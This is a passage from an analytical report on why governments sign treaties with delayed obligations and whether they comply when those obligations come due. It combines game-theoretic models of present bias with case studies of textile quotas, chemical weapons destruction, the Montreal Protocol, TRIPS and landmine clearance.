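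Among the domestic constraints that Haftel and Thompson tested, formal approval rules delayed entry into force the most. They scored each pair of states by the harder of its two ratification procedures, from no legislative vote to a supermajority. An increase of one standard deviation in this score lowered the rate of entry into force by more than 25 percent. Their model predicts that almost all treaties take effect within five years when neither state needs a legislative vote, but only about half do when one state needs majorities in two chambers. Broader political constraints, such as the number of parties and courts able to block a policy, lowered the rate by about 8 percent.

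These results support the two-level game, but they do not show whether legislatures were putting off a cost or disagreed with their governments. They also suggest that the states that would gain most from binding themselves may find it easiest to ratify. Haftel and Thompson cite research in which governments with weak domestic checks use investment treaties to make their promises credible, and they find that weak checks also speed up ratification.

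Some governments may not have needed to ratify a treaty to get what they wanted from it. Brazil signed fourteen investment treaties in the 1990s and had ratified none of them when Haftel and Thompson wrote. An important motive for signing was to move the domestic debate in favour of foreign investment. A government can also take credit for signing a treaty among many states while expecting others to block it.

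### Treaties that only one party would honour

A government that signs a treaty to bind its successors wants one that the opposition will have to keep. But Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that incumbents seeking re-election often want a treaty that may or may not be honoured, because it gives voters a reason to prefer them to their opponents.

In the 2016 version of Battaglini and Harstad's model, a country negotiates a treaty, holds an election, and then either complies or accepts a sanction. Compliance has a lower cost for a "green" party than for the median voter, and a higher cost for a "brown" party. Suppose the cost is 4 for the green party, 6 for the median voter and 8 for the brown party, and each prefers to comply whenever the sanction is larger than its own cost.

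| Sanction | Green party would comply | Median voter wants to comply | Brown party would comply | Who gains votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | No | No | Neither |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Brown |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Green |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

With a sanction of 9, either party would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to choose one over the other. A green incumbent can improve its chances of re-election with a sanction of 7, because the median voter then wants the country to comply and only the green party would do so. A brown incumbent prefers a sanction of 5, because the median voter then wants a government that will not comply. Both kinds of incumbent therefore choose weak treaties if they care enough about re-election. They also promise more than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that nobody will keep the promise.

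The self-commitment account predicts a sanction of 9 because the signing government wants compliance whoever wins the next election. Both accounts predict that democracies sign more treaties than secure autocracies, and both work best when the obligation starts after that election. We can therefore distinguish them by the strength of enforcement, but not by the number of signatures or a delayed start.

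The environmental record supports Battaglini and Harstad on this point. They observe that most environmental treaties lack effective monitoring or penalties. Their data cover 31 major agreements and 151 countries. According to a Cornell University release carried by Newswise, they found that democracies were more likely than other states to sign agreements, and that the agreements democracies signed were more likely to be weak. The United States, according to the release, signed 11 agreements that it did not ratify within a reasonable time.

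The unratified treaties are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Senate's two-thirds rule would produce the same pattern whatever the president intended. That rule also makes the strategy harder, since a treaty that only one political party would honour is unlikely to win two thirds of the votes. The strategy is easier where the executive can ratify alone or with a simple majority. Re-election also does not obviously explain why enforcement varies by subject. Battaglini and Harstad note that trade and arms control agreements have more specific enforcement provisions, although the leaders who negotiate them face elections too.

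The same government can also have both motives, and their balance depends on its electoral prospects. A leader in a close race gains most from a treaty that divides the parties. A leader who cannot run again, and whose party is sure to lose, gains nothing from dividing them and has a strong reason to make the treaty binding. Comparing the enforcement provisions these two kinds of leader negotiate would be a better test than counting weak treaties.

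## Will the signatories comply when the date arrives?

When a delayed obligation comes due, its burden is immediate, and the government in office has to decide whether to comply. The other members can retaliate if one government breaks the treaty, but nobody is left to retaliate if all of them would rather wait.

### When one government breaks the treaty

In the earlier example of a four-member deep treaty, with a β of 0.8 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, each state makes an effort of 16.25, compared with 10 under business as usual. A government that drops back to 10 for one period saves 82.0 in effort and suffers extra harm worth 62.5, so it gains 19.5. If the others then return to business as usual permanently, it loses 15.6 in each later period.

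The loss per later period is 0.8 times the immediate gain. In Harstad and Kessler's model, this ratio is always β, whatever the size of the deep treaty. All later periods together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ) relative to the present, before the government applies β. So even if retaliation is certain, a government complies only if βδ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means that β must be at least 1/δ − 1. If δ is 0.9, this minimum is about 0.11.

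The minimum rises quickly as periods get longer. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, δ is about 0.48 over 25 years, and the minimum is above 1. If members took a generation to notice and respond to a breach, they could not sustain any deep treaty, even without present bias.

Retaliation is rarely certain. Harstad and Kessler assume that the others return to business as usual with a reversion probability of q and otherwise carry on as before. They find that a deep treaty with m members is self-enforcing if

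(1 − q)(m − 1)ε/γ ≤ [(δ(1 + β) − 1)/(2δ)] · [(1 + (m − 1)ε/γ)/β − 1].

The left side grows with the chance that the other states carry on and with the value of their effort to the state that leaves. The last bracket is the extra effort the treaty requires, as a multiple of business-as-usual effort. If β is below 1/δ − 1, the right side is negative and the condition fails.

The proof assumes that a breach is permanent, so the offending state's later governments also stay at business as usual, and that the other members decide only once whether to respond. Under these assumptions, the next table lists what the government gains or loses by breaking the four-member treaty, with q at 0.5 and δ at 0.9.

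| β | Current period | Each later period if the others carry on | Each later period if they revert | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | -4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 19.5 | 3.1 | -15.6 | -36.7 |
| 0.5 | 128 | -16 | -64 | -232 |
| 0.15 | 2,939 | -211 | -441 | 6 |

Without present bias, the possible later gain and loss cancel out, so the government breaks the treaty for the immediate gain. At a β of 0.5, it loses from a permanent breach even if the others carry on, because its own successors stop making the effort it wants from them. At a β of 0.15, it still dislikes the later consequences, but the treaty requires an effort of 87, and the saving from skipping it today slightly outweighs the later losses, which the government discounts heavily.

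The largest self-enforcing coalition therefore grows and then shrinks as β falls. For the values in Harstad and Kessler's figure (q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a spillover ratio of 0.1), their condition gives these limits.

| β | Largest self-enforcing coalition |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 3 |
| Below 0.11 | None |

Participation usually limits coalition size more than compliance does, since only four states would join at a β of 0.8 and seven at 0.5. Compliance is the tighter limit if β is below about 0.24 or above about 0.97. With the same q and δ, a treaty on a purely global problem can have at most two members, and only if β is between about 0.26 and 0.85.

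These limits depend heavily on how likely the others are to respond.

| Reversion probability | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | None | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | None | 13 | 18 |
| 0.6 | Any size | Any size | 176 |

A change in q from 0.5 to 0.6 matters more than almost any change in β. Nobody can measure the chance of retaliation to within 10 percentage points, so the exact coalition sizes mean little. However, the table shows that a few present-biased states may keep a treaty even if they expect no retaliation, as long as each government believes its own breach would be permanent.

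### What if the breach lasts only one period?

A government controls its own decisions but not its successors'. If it skips one payment and the other members do not respond, the next government may well resume compliance. Harstad's chapter on the politics of global public goods tests this kind of breach for governments without present bias. Members of a deep treaty then comply if

q ≥ 1/δ − 1,

however many of them there are. At a δ of 0.9, a reversion probability of about 11 percent is enough. The permanent-breach test gives a very different answer for the same governments, since it requires a probability of about 56 percent.

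Harstad does not extend the one-period test to present-biased governments, but Harstad and Kessler's model allows it. The immediate gain is the same as before, and the government now expects the later loss only with probability q. It complies if

q ≥ (1/δ − 1)/β.

The required probability rises from 11 percent when β is 1 to 14 percent at 0.8, 22 percent at 0.5 and 74 percent at 0.15. Present bias always makes compliance harder under this test, although the effect is small unless the bias is strong.

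Harstad and Kessler's claim that present bias can improve compliance therefore depends on the breach being permanent. That assumption is reasonable when a state formally withdraws, or when its breach creates interests that later governments cannot easily remove. It is less reasonable for a missed payment or a late report, because the next government can resume paying or reporting.

A shallower treaty is easier to keep under the one-period test. If the four members at a β of 0.8 promise only half the extra effort (13.1 instead of 16.25), the reversion probability q that they need falls from 14 percent to about 5 percent. In Harstad's version, q is the chance that the others detect a breach and revert, so inspections and a credible response both raise it.

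The same distinction matters for a fixed-mandate convention. Harstad and Kessler call any convention that governments are willing to join self-enforcing, because withdrawal would lower a government's later payoffs whatever the others did. But on the due date, the government also gives full weight to the burden of the current period's effort. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.9, governments would agree to increase effort by up to 50 percent from the next period on, but when the date arrived they would carry out an increase of at most about 44 percent, and only if a breach ended the duty for their successors too. If the next government would resume anyway, a government that skips one period of a 25 percent increase gains 3.1 and loses nothing later, so the convention also needs some outside penalty.

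### What the general theory adds

Economists have also studied present-biased players in repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices period after period. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, reduce β and δ to a single effective discount factor,

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

The effective discount factor is the constant discount factor that gives the whole future the same total weight as β and δ do together. It is 0.88 when β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, and 0.82 when β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. Substituting it for δ in Harstad's formula gives the one-period thresholds above. When β is at its minimum of 1/δ − 1, the effective discount factor is one half.

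Chade and colleagues prove that players who discount steadily with this effective discount factor can sustain every outcome that the present-biased players can, and sometimes more. Present bias therefore never makes cooperation easier than steady discounting with the same effective discount factor.

They also find that the range of sustainable payoffs does not always grow as β rises. In their example, where δ is 0.7, the lowest average payoff the others can hold a player to rises from 0.100 when β is about 0.52 to 0.104 when β is about 0.57. To receive so little, the player must accept a loss now in return for a better payoff later. If it refuses, the others can punish it by lowering its later payoff, but only to about 0.18. A player with a higher β gives that 0.18 more weight, so it is more willing to refuse. In a related game, the same effect makes an efficient outcome unsustainable.

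The effect is small, and it disappears in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the worst outcome others can impose on a player is the one that occurs when nobody cooperates. A treaty whose only penalty is a return to business as usual resembles these games. In them, a higher β never reduces what players can sustain. The rise and fall in Harstad and Kessler's coalition sizes comes instead from the assumption that one government's breach commits its successors.

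Members might try to deter a breach with a punishment harsher than business as usual. Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, examine the worst punishment that players will carry out in games where all of them are alike and act alike. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, this punishment can be one very bad period followed by a moderately good outcome for ever. The players accept the bad period in return for the later outcome.

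Present-biased players need a larger reward, which makes the punishment as a whole milder. The paper's formulas imply a large effect in a standard model of two identical firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are very patient and have no present bias, they can hold each other's later profits down to zero. With β at 0.8, they cannot push average later profits below 69 percent of the normal competitive level, and with β at 0.5, the floor is 90 percent. Present-biased states may likewise be unable to threaten one another with anything much worse than business as usual.

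If the bias fades over several periods, as it does when incumbents have an electoral advantage, the harshest punishment may have to alternate between better and worse periods indefinitely. Governments are unlikely to coordinate on such a complicated punishment.

Governments that enforce their own fiscal rules have the same difficulty. In Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement*, a deficit limit holds only if a present-biased government prefers keeping it to suffering the penalty for breaking it, and is also willing to carry out that penalty.

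### Would the other members carry out the threat?

If the other members respond to a breach by returning to business as usual, they hurt themselves too. In the four-member treaty with a β of 0.8, each would lose 15.6 per later period, as much as the offender. All four would therefore rather restart the treaty after a breach, and a government that expects them to do so has little to fear from breaching it.

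In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Harstad and Kessler, drawing on Asheim (1997), still consider a treaty sturdier than a government's promise to itself, because a state that breaks the treaty needs the other members' consent to restart it. The threat to withhold consent survives renegotiation if carrying it out hurts the offender more than the other members, or if the offender has no bargaining power over the terms of the restart.

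For example, the other members could demand compensation before they restart the treaty. The offending government gains 19.5 from a one-period breach. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.9, it counts each unit that its successor must pay next period as 0.72, so a demand for about 27 would deter it if the demand were certain to be made. The successor would pay, because restoring the treaty is worth about 140 to it. The other members would have no reason to waive the demand, because they would receive the money.

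This argument applies to a breach by one government, where other states can gain by refusing the offender a free restart. Harstad and Kessler do not discuss a decision by all the members to defer, and their reasoning does not extend to it. When every member wants to defer, no state whose consent is required has a reason to withhold it.

Asheim's paper suggests why the protection disappears. It treats a person revising a plan and a group renegotiating an agreement as two cases of the same problem. A treaty's members acting together can change their plan without persuading anyone else, just as the lone government can.

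### When all the members want to wait

The members of every deep treaty between present-biased states are tempted to postpone together, because once the cost is immediate, the effort that is best for them as a group in that period is only β times the treaty level. Harstad and Kessler do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas.

In the four-member treaty, the members would all prefer an effort of 13 in the current period to the treaty level of 16.25, and each would gain 5.3 from a one-off relaxation. If β is 0.5, the treaty level rises to 26 while the preferred level stays at 13, so the gain rises to 84.5. The members still want their successors to meet the full treaty level, but when the next period comes, those successors want a one-off relaxation too.

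A sophisticated group may resist relaxing the duty if it expects one relaxation to lead to another in every later period. The loss in each later period is again β times the immediate gain, so this expectation is enough to deter the group if β is at least 1/δ − 1. But the group has to believe that it could not relax the duty once and then return to the treaty.

One-off duties show the problem more clearly. In the 10-and-12 example, carrying out the measure immediately has a negative value for the government in office, so the members would want to cancel the duty. Suppose instead that the benefit is 15, perhaps because each state gains 12 from its own measure and 3 from the others'. With β at 0.75 and δ at 1, the members value their choices on the due date as follows.

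| Decision | Value to each member's present government |
|---|---|
| Act now | 1.25 |
| Act next period | 3.75 |
| Never act | 0 |

A naive group postpones for one period, expecting to comply in the next, and makes the same decision at every later due date. A sophisticated group that expects endless deferral complies now, because complying now is worth 1.25 to it and never complying is worth nothing.

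Foresight helps much less if the group expects the delay to end. If δ is 0.95, acting now is worth 0.69 and acting next period is worth 3.03. The value of waiting falls by 5 percent with each further period of delay, but it stays above 0.69 for delays of up to 29 periods. Sophisticated members therefore comply on time only if they expect a postponement to last at least 30 periods. They accept shorter delays when the measure is more valuable, up to nine periods if the benefit is 20 and up to three if it is 30.

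Whether the members act on time can therefore depend on what happens under the treaty if they miss the date. If they can move the date by one period, acting now is worth 0.69 to them and postponing is worth 3.03, so they postpone. If missing the date cancels the duty and they doubt that they could negotiate another treaty, the alternative to acting is worth zero, so they act. Cancelling the duty is riskier, because a delay for a good technical reason would also end the treaty.

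### Rules that make postponement harder

The most direct protection is to make any decision to postpone take effect only after a delay. Suppose that amendments take effect one period after the members adopt them. Today's governments can then change only future duties, which they want carried out on time. In the example with a δ of 0.95, they value acting next period at 3.03 and acting a period later at 2.88, so they would vote against postponing next period's action. A notice period for withdrawal works the same way, provided governments comply until it ends.

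The members could still agree to waive the gap. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that the parties to a contract can usually rewrite it if they all consent, and that courts do not typically interfere. They add that this freedom can leave the parties worse off from the start. States have at least as much freedom to replace a treaty. A gap is harder to waive if national legislatures must approve each amendment, because governments cannot skip that step on their own.

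The voting rule matters when members differ in present bias. A member without present bias values immediate action at 4.25 and a one-period delay at 4.04, so it would veto a postponement if amendments required unanimity. Under majority rule, the others could outvote it. But unanimity also lets one state block a sensible correction or demand concessions for its consent, and it doesn't prevent postponement if all the members are similarly biased.

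Early duties can reduce the work left on the due date. If states complete 4 of the 10 units of work beforehand, acting on time is worth 4.69 instead of 0.69, and the longest delay that a sophisticated group would accept falls from 29 periods to 5. The early work is itself an immediate burden, so it has to be small enough, or useful enough by itself, for the signing government to accept it.

Harstad's chapter on international cooperation describes a similar role for technology. A state that has invested in renewable energy gains less from burning fossil fuel, so its promise to cut emissions is more credible. When emission limits are hard to enforce, the best self-enforcing agreement requires more investment than would otherwise be efficient. But investment can also weaken retaliation, because a state with plenty of clean energy has less reason to return to high emissions when another state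 breaks the treaty. So if the investment requirement is harder to enforce than the emission limits, the best agreement may limit investment.

A deposit turns the later consequences of delay into an immediate loss. In the example, each state gains 2.34 by postponing for one period instead of acting on time, so a deposit of 2.4 that it forfeits on the due date if it postpones is enough to prevent delay. If the refund or forfeit comes a period later, the deposit has to be about 3.3, because the government discounts it. Lending 2.4 for one period costs the signing government about 0.69 in present value, much less than the 3.03 it gains if its successor acts on time.

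Deposits deter a lone offender even if the members control the fund, since the other members have no reason to return the offender's deposit. But members that agree to postpone the duty together would also vote to refund themselves. To deter joint postponement, an outside body has to hold the deposits under terms that the members cannot change on their own. Paying forfeited deposits to states or organisations that want the duty carried out would give them a reason to refuse a waiver.

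Staggered elections can also help prevent postponement. If present bias comes from turnover, a government with most of its term ahead gains little from a one-year extension, because it would probably still be in office when the obligation took effect. A government that faces an election within the year has more to gain. A short extension would therefore rarely suit every member, and would usually fail under a unanimity rule. A five-year extension would span an election in every state with four-year terms, so staggered elections offer little protection against long postponements.

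Elections also affect whether leaders keep cooperating. Sahuguet and Conconi, in *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, model two countries whose policymakers serve renewable terms that end at different times. They find that full cooperation is possible only if the policymakers can stand for re-election. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, show that the prospect of re-election can make cooperation easier to sustain than it is between leaders who never leave office.

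The same incentive can work against a treaty if voters pay most attention to recent events. A leader may break it in an election year because the harmful consequences appear only after the vote. Conconi and Sahuguet find that in this case incumbents may also collude to help one another get re-elected. If several members hold elections at about the same time, their leaders could agree to postpone an unpopular obligation until after the elections.

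## What does the record of real treaties show?

Delayed obligations in several treaties have now come due, so we can compare what governments did with what their predecessors promised. The table covers six of these obligations. All come from well-known treaties that took effect, so the sample probably overstates how well delayed obligations work. Climate pledges under the Paris Agreement are a poorer test, because governments can revise them without penalty.

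| Duty | Delay | What happened at the due date | Why it held or slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| End textile import quotas (World Trade Organization) | 10 years, to January 2005 | The quotas ended on time, most of them on the last day | The agreement expired by itself, and exporters could block an extension |
| Destroy chemical weapons (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 10 years, to April 2007, extendable to April 2012 | Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023 | The work was larger and slower than expected, and few members wanted to punish the delay |
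| Phase out ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries (Montreal Protocol) | 10 years behind developed countries; main final date January 2010 | Nearly all complied | A fund paid for the change |
| Freeze use of HFC coolants in most developing countries (Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol) | About 7 years, to January 2024 | Almost all complied | Limits were generous, and the fund helped |
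| Protect intellectual property in the least developed countries (TRIPS agreement) | 11 years, to January 2006 | Members extended the deadline to 2013, 2021 and then 2034 | Extensions were available on request and cost other members little |
| Clear minefields (Mine Ban Convention) | 10 years after joining; first deadlines in 2009 | About thirty states have finished and about as many have not | Extensions are renewable, and some states found or laid more mines |

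The textile and chemical weapons cases are the most informative because in both, powerful states faced a large burden on a date they had accepted years earlier.

### Textile quotas

By the 1990s, rich countries had limited textile and clothing imports from developing countries for decades. Under an agreement that took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, Canada, the European Union, Norway and the United States had ten years to end their quotas. They had to bring at least 16 percent of the trade, by volume, under normal trade rules immediately, another 17 percent in 1998, 18 percent in 2002, and the remaining 49 percent on 1 January 2005 (Nordås 2004, *The Global Textile and Clothing Industry post the Agreement on Textiles*).

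The importers chose which products to free first, and the agreement's list included goods that had never been under quota. In the first stage, they removed only one quota, Canada's on work gloves. By the third stage they had run out of unrestricted goods, so they turned to little-used quotas. The European Union removed 37 quotas then, and exporters had been filling less than half of the allowance in 28 of them.

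| Importer | Quota limits in 1995 | Left to the last day | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 295 | 239 | 81% |
| European Union | 218 | 167 | 77% |
| United States | 758 | 701 | 92% |

All of them kept to the letter of the agreement. Present-biased governments would do this, each meeting the minimum and leaving the rest to a successor, but a patient government with a strong textile lobby could have done the same, because the burden was shrinking while it waited. Employment in American clothing factories fell from 814,000 in 1995 to 358,000 in 2002, with nearly all the quotas still in place, according to Nordås's figures.

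In March 2004, as the date approached, manufacturers from the United States, Turkey and Mexico called for the quotas to continue until the end of 2007, according to *Assuring Development Gains from the International Trading System and Trade Negotiations* (2004), a note by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. About 40 associations from some 20 countries signed a follow-up statement in June. Mauritius, Bangladesh and Nepal, which feared losing their guaranteed market share to larger exporters, asked for an emergency WTO meeting, but the members could not agree to hold one. In July, China Daily's *Textile sector relieved over quota abolition* (2004) reported that the Bush administration had turned down more than 130 members of Congress who wanted it to seek a delay.

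The deadline held partly because the quotas would end without any further decision. The WTO describes the agreement as the only one it has had with "self-destruction built in". Anyone who wanted to keep the quotas had to negotiate a new agreement with the exporters, and large exporters such as China and India expected to gain when the quotas ended. Every member preferred to wait in the previous section's examples of joint postponement, whereas some members here would have lost by waiting and had the power to refuse.

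The promise to end the textile quotas was also part of a larger bargain. Developing countries had accepted rules on services and intellectual property partly in return for it, and UNCTAD warned that changing it might undo the whole package. Retailers and importers in the rich countries lobbied for the deadline too. The date also fell two months after an American presidential election, so the administration could let the quotas expire without facing voters soon afterwards.

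The general duty held, but importers postponed part of it for China, the exporter they feared most. Chinese exports surged in 2005, and the European Union and the United States each negotiated new limits on some Chinese goods. The EU limits lasted until the end of 2007 and the US limits until the end of 2008. Both relied on a special safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the WTO.

### Chemical weapons

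The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It gave members ten years to destroy their stockpiles and allowed extensions of up to five more years. Its interim targets were to destroy 1, 20 and 45 percent of the stockpiles. Russia missed the first target, due in 2000, and did not open its first destruction plant until December 2002.

*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) records how each state fared. The last two completion dates come from announcements by the OPCW (2017, 2023), the organisation that carries out the convention.

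| State | Stockpile, in tons | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 | December 2008, after an extension | July 2008 |
| India | About 2,000 | April 2009, after an extension | March 2009 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | April 2012, after an extension | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 | April 2012, after an extension | July 2023 |

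South Korea finished five months before its extended deadline and India one month before its own, so an extension did not always lead to another delay. Albania did not ask for an extension and missed its deadline by about three months, reportedly because its incinerator burned out.

Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, had different problems. Russia had destroyed 60 percent of its stockpile by the end of 2011, up from 49 percent a year earlier. It had started late and depended partly on foreign money. In 2002 the G8 group of large economies had promised to raise up to 20 billion dollars over ten years for a programme that included destroying chemical weapons. The United States had destroyed 90 percent by the end of 2011 but took another eleven and a half years to destroy the rest. The remaining weapons were in Colorado and Kentucky, where Congress had required alternatives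 to incineration because of local opposition, and the new plants were not ready.

Present bias could have contributed to the delays. A destruction plant requires heavy spending before it destroys anything, so a government that overweights current spending will start building too late. But Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and the safety objections in the United States were real. The Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline* quotes the OPCW's head as saying the convention's drafters had perhaps underestimated the effort and resources required.

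The members could not legally extend the deadline past April 2012. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) left both the deadline and the duty in place. It required Russia, the United States and Libya, all of which were behind schedule, to each name a completion date, report on progress at every regular meeting of the executive council, and invite delegations to see the work. It did not call the delay a violation. The members approved the decision by 101 votes to 1. Iran voted against it and wanted a finding of non-compliance and a strict new time limit.

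The two late states continued, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of weapons that members had declared. The reports and visits may have helped, but both governments also wanted to get rid of ageing weapons that were dangerous to store. The case shows that states can still fulfil a duty after missing its deadline when they want the result, but it is weaker evidence about duties that a government would gladly abandon.

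### The same governments under different treaties

The least developed countries accepted delayed obligations under both the Montreal Protocol and TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. They largely met their Montreal obligations but have repeatedly postponed those under TRIPS. Their own present bias cannot explain the difference, since many of the same governments made both promises.

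The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, requires its members to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat) let developing countries whose use was low delay compliance by ten years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that they could increase their use in the meantime. Their deadline for most of the chemicals was 1 January 2010, and soon afterwards the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations body that serves the protocol, reported that trends suggested full compliance. Breaches still occur, but they tend to be small and openly reported. Israel, for example, reported that it had exceeded its limit for one group of chemicals in 2024 and said it was preparing a plan to return to compliance.

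The delay worked partly because richer members helped developing countries pay to comply. Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' compliance depends on receiving financial help and technology. If a government reports that it cannot comply because the help falls short, the members cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the case. The protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for projects as countries carry them out, so a present-biased government does not have to bear the cost now for a reward later.

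Under TRIPS, the least developed countries had until January 2006 to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks to the agreement's standard. WTO members extended the deadline to July 2013, then July 2021, then July 2034, with separate extensions for medicines. The agreement requires members to grant an extension whenever a least developed country makes a justified request. These countries account for a small share of world trade, so other governments had little reason to resist.

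The repeated extensions need not involve a preference reversal, though they resemble the endless postponement of a naive group. A poor country that imports nearly all its medicines and technology may lose from strict patents in every period. If so, it would have accepted the duty only as part of a package and wanted to postpone it even without present bias.

### What governments do while they wait

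The Montreal Protocol's newest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, limits HFCs, coolants that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. It also reports that the fund has approved 174.5 million dollars for plans in 91 countries.

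The early targets were easy for most developing countries. From 2024, they had to keep their HFC use at or below a baseline equal to their average use from 2020 to 2022 plus 65 percent of their baseline for the older chemicals that HFCs replace, which leaves many of them room to increase their use. EIA (2026), a briefing by the campaign group the Environmental Investigation Agency, calculates that 82 percent of the national plans so far allow HFC use to keep rising until at least 2029. Even so, 14 of 122 countries with data for 2023 or 2024 reported use above their baseline (EIA 2025), although errors in the baselines may explain some of the excess. The first required cut for most developing countries, 10 percent, comes in 2029, and the cut must reach 80 percent by 2045.

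The rule also rewards heavy use before the duty begins. Each extra tonne of HFCs used in one of the three baseline years raises the baseline by a third of a tonne, which allows the country to use about 5.5 more tonnes between 2024 and 2044 under the amendment's schedule. Developing countries' use fell after 2022, the last baseline year for most of them, so some of the earlier use may have been an attempt to raise the baseline. A July draft of the Ozone Secretariat's briefing presents the fall as a significant achievement, well ahead of their obligations. Ten hot countries have a later schedule, with baseline years from 2024 to 2026, and their figures will show whether use peaks in the last baseline year again.

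The formal models leave out this drawback of delay because a state's duty in them does not depend on what it does between signature and the due date. A treaty can avoid the problem by measuring cuts from a year that precedes the negotiations.

Members of the Mine Ban Convention have used the time before their deadlines less successfully. As the first clearance deadlines approached, 15 states asked for more time, and the members granted every request at their meeting in November 2008. One of the 15, the United Kingdom, had not started to clear the Falkland Islands when it applied. It received ten more years and later a further extension, and finished in 2020. Other states could not estimate the work until they had surveyed their minefields, and wars since then have created new ones. The convention allows extensions of up to ten years each and does not limit their number. But a government that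 requests an extension must explain the delay and submit a plan, which makes postponement more visible than it would be under a treaty with no deadline.

### Do democracies join more treaties?

If present bias comes from elections, states whose governments change often should be more willing to sign treaties that bind their successors. Several studies find that democracies join more environmental treaties. Neumayer (2002), in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, compared countries and found that democracies signed and ratified more environmental agreements, reported more reliably under the convention on trade in endangered species, and protected a larger share of their land. Battaglini and Harstad's data on 31 agreements, described earlier, suggest the same pattern, and Harstad and Kessler believe that their account of political turnover can better explain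 it.

Their formula for β shows how large the effect could be. The governing party in the earlier example has an even chance of holding office later, so its β is 0.75 and it will accept a fixed-mandate convention that raises effort by up to 67 percent. If it has a 95 percent chance of staying in office, β is 0.975 and the limit is 5 percent.

But the formula depends on turnover and disagreement, not on democracy as such. A corrupt ruler who values a dollar six times as much in office as out of it, and has a 70 percent chance of staying in power, also has a β of 0.75. Unstable autocracies should therefore behave more like contested democracies than like secure autocracies. A study that only separates democracies from other states cannot test this prediction.

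The pattern has several other possible explanations. Democracies are richer on average, and their voters and campaign groups can press for environmental protection. Battaglini and Harstad's own explanation, that incumbents sign weak treaties to win votes, also predicts more signatures. Harstad and Kessler cite a variant by Spycher, in which a government hostile to a treaty negotiates an unpopular one because its political rivals would ratify it and lose votes. They also cite Marchiori and colleagues, who find that a government may join a treaty to strengthen its hand against domestic lobbies.

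Mansfield and Pevehouse (2008), in *Democratization and the Varieties of International Organizations*, come closer to the self-commitment account. They argue that countries moving towards democracy join certain international organisations because membership makes reforms harder to reverse. Leaders join to convince audiences at home and abroad that the reforms will last. A government without present bias could also want this if it feared a return to authoritarian rule.

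If turnover explains the democratic advantage, the advantage should be largest for mostly domestic problems and for duties that begin after the next election, and it should grow with polarisation. By contrast, wealth or active campaign groups would also favour treaties with immediate duties. The studies described here do not test for these differences, so the link between democracy and treaties is compatible with the turnover theory but gives it little support.

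### Measuring present bias in officials and groups

Researchers can also measure decision-makers' preferences more directly. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their choices with those of ordinary citizens in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement. For example, they were more inclined to stick with a failing investment because they had already spent money on it. They also discounted future rewards differently.

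A difference in discounting does not by itself show a difference in β. Such tests would also miss any bias that comes from electoral turnover, because a politician could be consistent about personal money and still prefer that the next government bear the burden of a treaty.

*Fickle groups* (Chaudhry and Hussain, 2024) tested for present bias more directly, with 425 female community health workers in Pakistan. The workers had to divide household visits between two days a week apart. They chose a split one week before the first day, and chose again on that day before starting work. They made some decisions alone and others in randomly formed pairs, each at 15 different rates for exchanging visits on one day for visits on the other. The experimenters picked one of each worker's 30 decisions at random and put it into effect, so the workers had a reason to answer honestly.

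When the first day arrived, individuals gave it about 9 percent fewer visits than they had chosen a week earlier, and pairs gave it about 13 percent fewer. If the burden of visits rises with the square of their number, as it does for effort in Harstad and Kessler's model, and each visit put off adds one later, these figures imply a β of roughly 0.83 for individuals and 0.77 for pairs. Both values are close to those in this report's examples, although a period here is a week rather than a term of office.

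The more biased member of a pair had more influence on its joint choice, and differences between the members' discount rates and bargaining power also mattered. This is evidence against the idea that a committee will correct its members' impatience. It also agrees with Jackson and Yariv's finding that groups show present bias, but Chaudhry and Hussain note that earlier work with monetary rewards and non-random groups found the opposite difference between individuals and groups. Two health workers sharing a week's visits also differ greatly from a cabinet, which has advisers, written plans and parties that expect to face elections.

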